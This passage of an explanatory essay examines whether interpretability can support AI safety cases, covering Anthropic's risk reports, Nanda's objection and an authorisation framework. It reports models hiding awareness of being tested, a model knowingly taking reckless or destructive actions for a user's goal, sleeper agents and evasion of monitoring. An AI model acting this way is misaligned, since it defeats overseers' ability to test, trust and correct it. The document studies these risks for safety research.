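Even with all its features, the crosscoder described some layers badly. Its scores fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. A score of 1 means a layer's description fully preserves the model's performance, and 0 means it does no better than deleting the layer's activity. Such a weak description of the last layer would be a poor basis for a safety claim, even if researchers solved the problem of compounding errors. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes another kind of automation, a search with provable guarantees for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

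### Language models as policies over text

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, which may include instructions, documents and the results of earlier commands. Its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which software usually draws at random from probabilities the network computes. When a model works as an agent, some of its tokens form commands that a computer runs.

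Nobody could check every input to such a policy, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Stating exactly what to prove is also hard. The method of Gross and colleagues works with any measure of performance that engineers can define formally, but "does not sabotage the company's research" is much harder to define that way than "outputs the largest number".

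Researchers have therefore proposed using interpretability in safety cases as evidence that falls short of proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this proposal and suggests that researchers might identify and alter a model's internal representations of harmful concepts such as deception. It adds that researchers still need to develop methods that work on large systems and find flaws better than tests of outputs alone.

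In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three possible safety cases for models with advanced strategic abilities. One relied on mechanistic interpretability, one on safeguards designed to work even against an uncooperative model, and one on the incentives that training creates. He acknowledged that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

In the interpretability sketch, developers would look for "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them while the model was in use. If these features activated more than a handful of times, the developers would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

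Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find such features. The usual methods learn features from examples in which those features are active, but a feature of high concern should almost never be active in ordinary use. Developers could instead study the model before its safety training, feed it records of harmful behaviour that it had not produced itself, instruct it to behave badly, or disturb its internal activity until it did. In every case, they would be relying on a feature found under artificial conditions to work the same way in deployment. Goldowsky-Dill thought they could gather enough evidence to make this likely, but not enough to be highly confident.

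A reply defending the sketch agreed that this was an open problem. If single features prove too ambiguous, the rule could combine several. For example, it might apply when a feature for harmful intent is active and the features that attribute that intent to a fictional character are not. The difficulty is similar to that of cell 1 in the delivery robot's corridor, but here developers cannot place the model in the missing state because they do not know which texts would produce it.

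### What developers' reports rely on

Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its developer or users in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic said it knew of no comparable document from another leading developer. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman (2025) reports that the analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine routes to serious harm. He also reports that the traditional approach, which rests on capability, alignment and control, proved inadequate for the models of the time.

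The report put the risk at "very low but not negligible". It based this estimate on Opus 4's limited abilities, the lack of evidence for consistent dangerous goals, the model's similarity to earlier ones, and monitoring and security. Opus 4 often made clear errors on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and it was poor at hiding what it was doing. The argument relied only slightly on evidence about the model's internals. Anthropic wrote that it would have wanted to rely on such evidence somewhat more if it had not already deployed similar models.

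A safety argument based on models' limited ability becomes weaker as models improve. The pilot report predicted that models in the fairly near future might be able to deliberately defeat many of its assessments and safeguards.

Interpretability became more prominent in 2026. Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 again found a "very low but not negligible" risk. The alignment assessment behind it included interpretability investigations alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside testing. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April, researchers looked for features linked to unsafe behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, notes on that work, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic estimated that in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts, the model's internal activity reflected the possibility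 that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

That estimate is useful to a safety case even though it weakens it. If a model can recognise a test without revealing it, good behaviour in tests is less convincing evidence of good behaviour in use, and developers could not have discovered this from the outputs. Similarly, Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time, which makes simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation.

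Each finding reveals a problem without showing that there are no others. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. So the models' behavior prompted the revision, rather than an explanation of how they work.

### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, now rejects his earlier view that interpretability would be the reliable way to detect a deceptive AI system. Many people have shared that hope because they think a capable system could tell its overseers whatever they wanted to hear, but that faking its internal calculations would be much harder. Nanda accepts that tests of outputs have deep flaws, but says people often overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability.

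Current methods miss some features and misread others, and researchers have no record of what a model is calculating to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases, and a capable model might learn to calculate in ways the available tools could not read. Above all, Nanda doubts that anyone could prove that a mechanism is absent from a model. If researchers understood 99% of a model and found no mechanism for deception, one could still be in the remaining 1%. He is more hopeful that interpretability could show that a model is deceptive.

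Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. By the rule of three, a detector would have to catch 3,000 deceptive models in a row before developers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. Goldowsky-Dill notes that creating even highly realistic examples of scheming models for testing seems difficult. Those examples would also have to resemble the deceptive model that developers eventually encountered, which nobody could verify in advance.

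Defenders of interpretability can answer that no other method does better on some of these problems. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models with harmful behaviour that standard tests fail to reveal, and then detected that behaviour from the models' internal activity. Barez and colleagues therefore expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. But in those experiments the researchers knew the behaviour was there because they had trained it into the models.

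Nanda agrees that interpretability is useful as one of several safeguards. Simple detectors that read a model's activity take little enough compute to run all the time, and they can trigger a check that takes more. Researchers could also alter the activity linked to recognising a test and see whether the model behaves differently when it treats the situation as real.

How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal detector misses 20%. If their failures are independent, 2% of deceptive models get past both. If every model that fools the tests also evades the detector, 10% get past both. Safety cases that combine the two methods need evidence about how far their failures overlap.

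Nanda also qualifies his forecast by allowing that AI systems doing interpretability research on a huge scale could produce breakthroughs he cannot foresee.

### Authorisation without an explanation

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) questions whether developers should need a mechanistic explanation before deployment. The paper accepts that such an explanation is useful evidence, but argues that making it the deciding condition is a fallacy.

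They compare AI systems with surgeons. Nobody explains how a surgeon's brain reaches each decision before letting her operate. Hospitals and regulators rely on examinations, supervised practice, a defined field of work, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw her licence. Konrad and colleagues propose similar conditions for each use of an AI system:

- permission limited to a stated domain;
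- outputs that others can check independently;
- monitoring after release;
- a named party who is responsible;
- a way for affected people to appeal;
- triggers, set in advance, for restricting or withdrawing the system.

A high-stakes use must meet all six, and excellent results on one cannot make up for failure on another. The permission covers only a particular use because ability in one task is weak evidence of ability in another. In one cited field experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but those who used it on one complex task were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

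Konrad and colleagues also argue that understanding a model does not guarantee control over it. In one clinical study, researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model's output reflected it. This is good evidence against relying on interpretability to correct a model, but weaker evidence against using it to decide on deployment, because a regulator who learns that a model's output omits hazards can refuse permission without knowing how to repair the model.

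The comparison with surgeons works best for errors that are visible, limited and repeated. A hospital can notice that one surgeon's patients do badly and suspend her. This approach offers little protection against a single catastrophic failure, or against a system that behaves well whenever it detects monitoring. Konrad and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that inspecting a system's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, and would require it wherever it is the only reliable way. They deny only that it should be required for every use or that it is enough by itself. For uses where deception could be catastrophic, their position is closer to that of interpretability's defenders than the paper's title suggests.

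Monitoring also has to take place. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States. The documents for only 62 of them included a prospective study of performance after release. By Konrad and colleagues' own standard, this gap would be enough to block authorisation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a similar lapse among the topics of Anthropic's August 2026 report, in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

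A shield could block harmful actions before they happen, but it requires a precise safety property and a model of the environment, and developers have neither for most of what a language model does.

### The six requirements applied to large models

Current evidence about large models meets some of the requirements for a whole-policy description in part, and fails two of them clearly.

Developers declare a range in broad terms. Anthropic's February 2026 report names the model and describes its main uses inside the company, such as coding and generating data. Konrad and colleagues propose that developers also measure the share of real requests that fall within the permitted domain. Even a share of 99% would leave 10,000 requests in every million outside it. A domain such as "coding" also includes an enormous variety of texts, including malicious instructions hidden in a file that the model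 reads.

One clear failure of current methods is that they don't cover rare states. Barez and colleagues report that these methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour, and that tools which work on familiar inputs can fail on new ones without warning. The features identified in Claude Mythos Preview came from one middle layer of one version of the model. Computation is a further limit, since a detailed analysis across the layers of a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the leading models are far larger. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they examined, for example by replacing "No deception circuit exists" with something like "we found none among the connections with the top 10% of influence scores".

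There is some evidence about the features that reveal what a model pursues. It includes the findings about hidden awareness of tests and about transgressive actions, which a decision tree fitted to outputs could not have provided. But a feature with a convincing label may have no effect on the model's behaviour, as Barez and colleagues warn, and one with a harmless label may contribute to deception. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that research on how models refuse harmful requests can suggest useful tests for particular models but does not certify their overall safety.

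The other clear failure is the error bound. To study a large model, researchers often replace parts of it with a simpler network whose features they can read. The replacement can produce the same output as the original by a different calculation, so finding no deceptive mechanism in the replacement does not show that the original has none. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed bounding the difference between the two as future research. The bounds from crosscoders are uninformative even for a whole model that writes children's stories.

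Developers link actions to outcomes by describing routes to harm, such as a model inserting into code a hidden weakness that its successors could exploit. They assess each route by judgement, and the 2026 reports give the results in words such as "low", not as probabilities. Reviewers can question those judgements, but they cannot add a rating of "low" to an error rate, as they could add the figure p for the drones.

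*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* contains the best current proposal for a form that a person can check. Decision-makers would have to show that they can explain a safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and would have to list what they do not understand. The researchers worked through an example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its machines. They devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. They also found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but leading developers do not currently make these safety cases available to customers.
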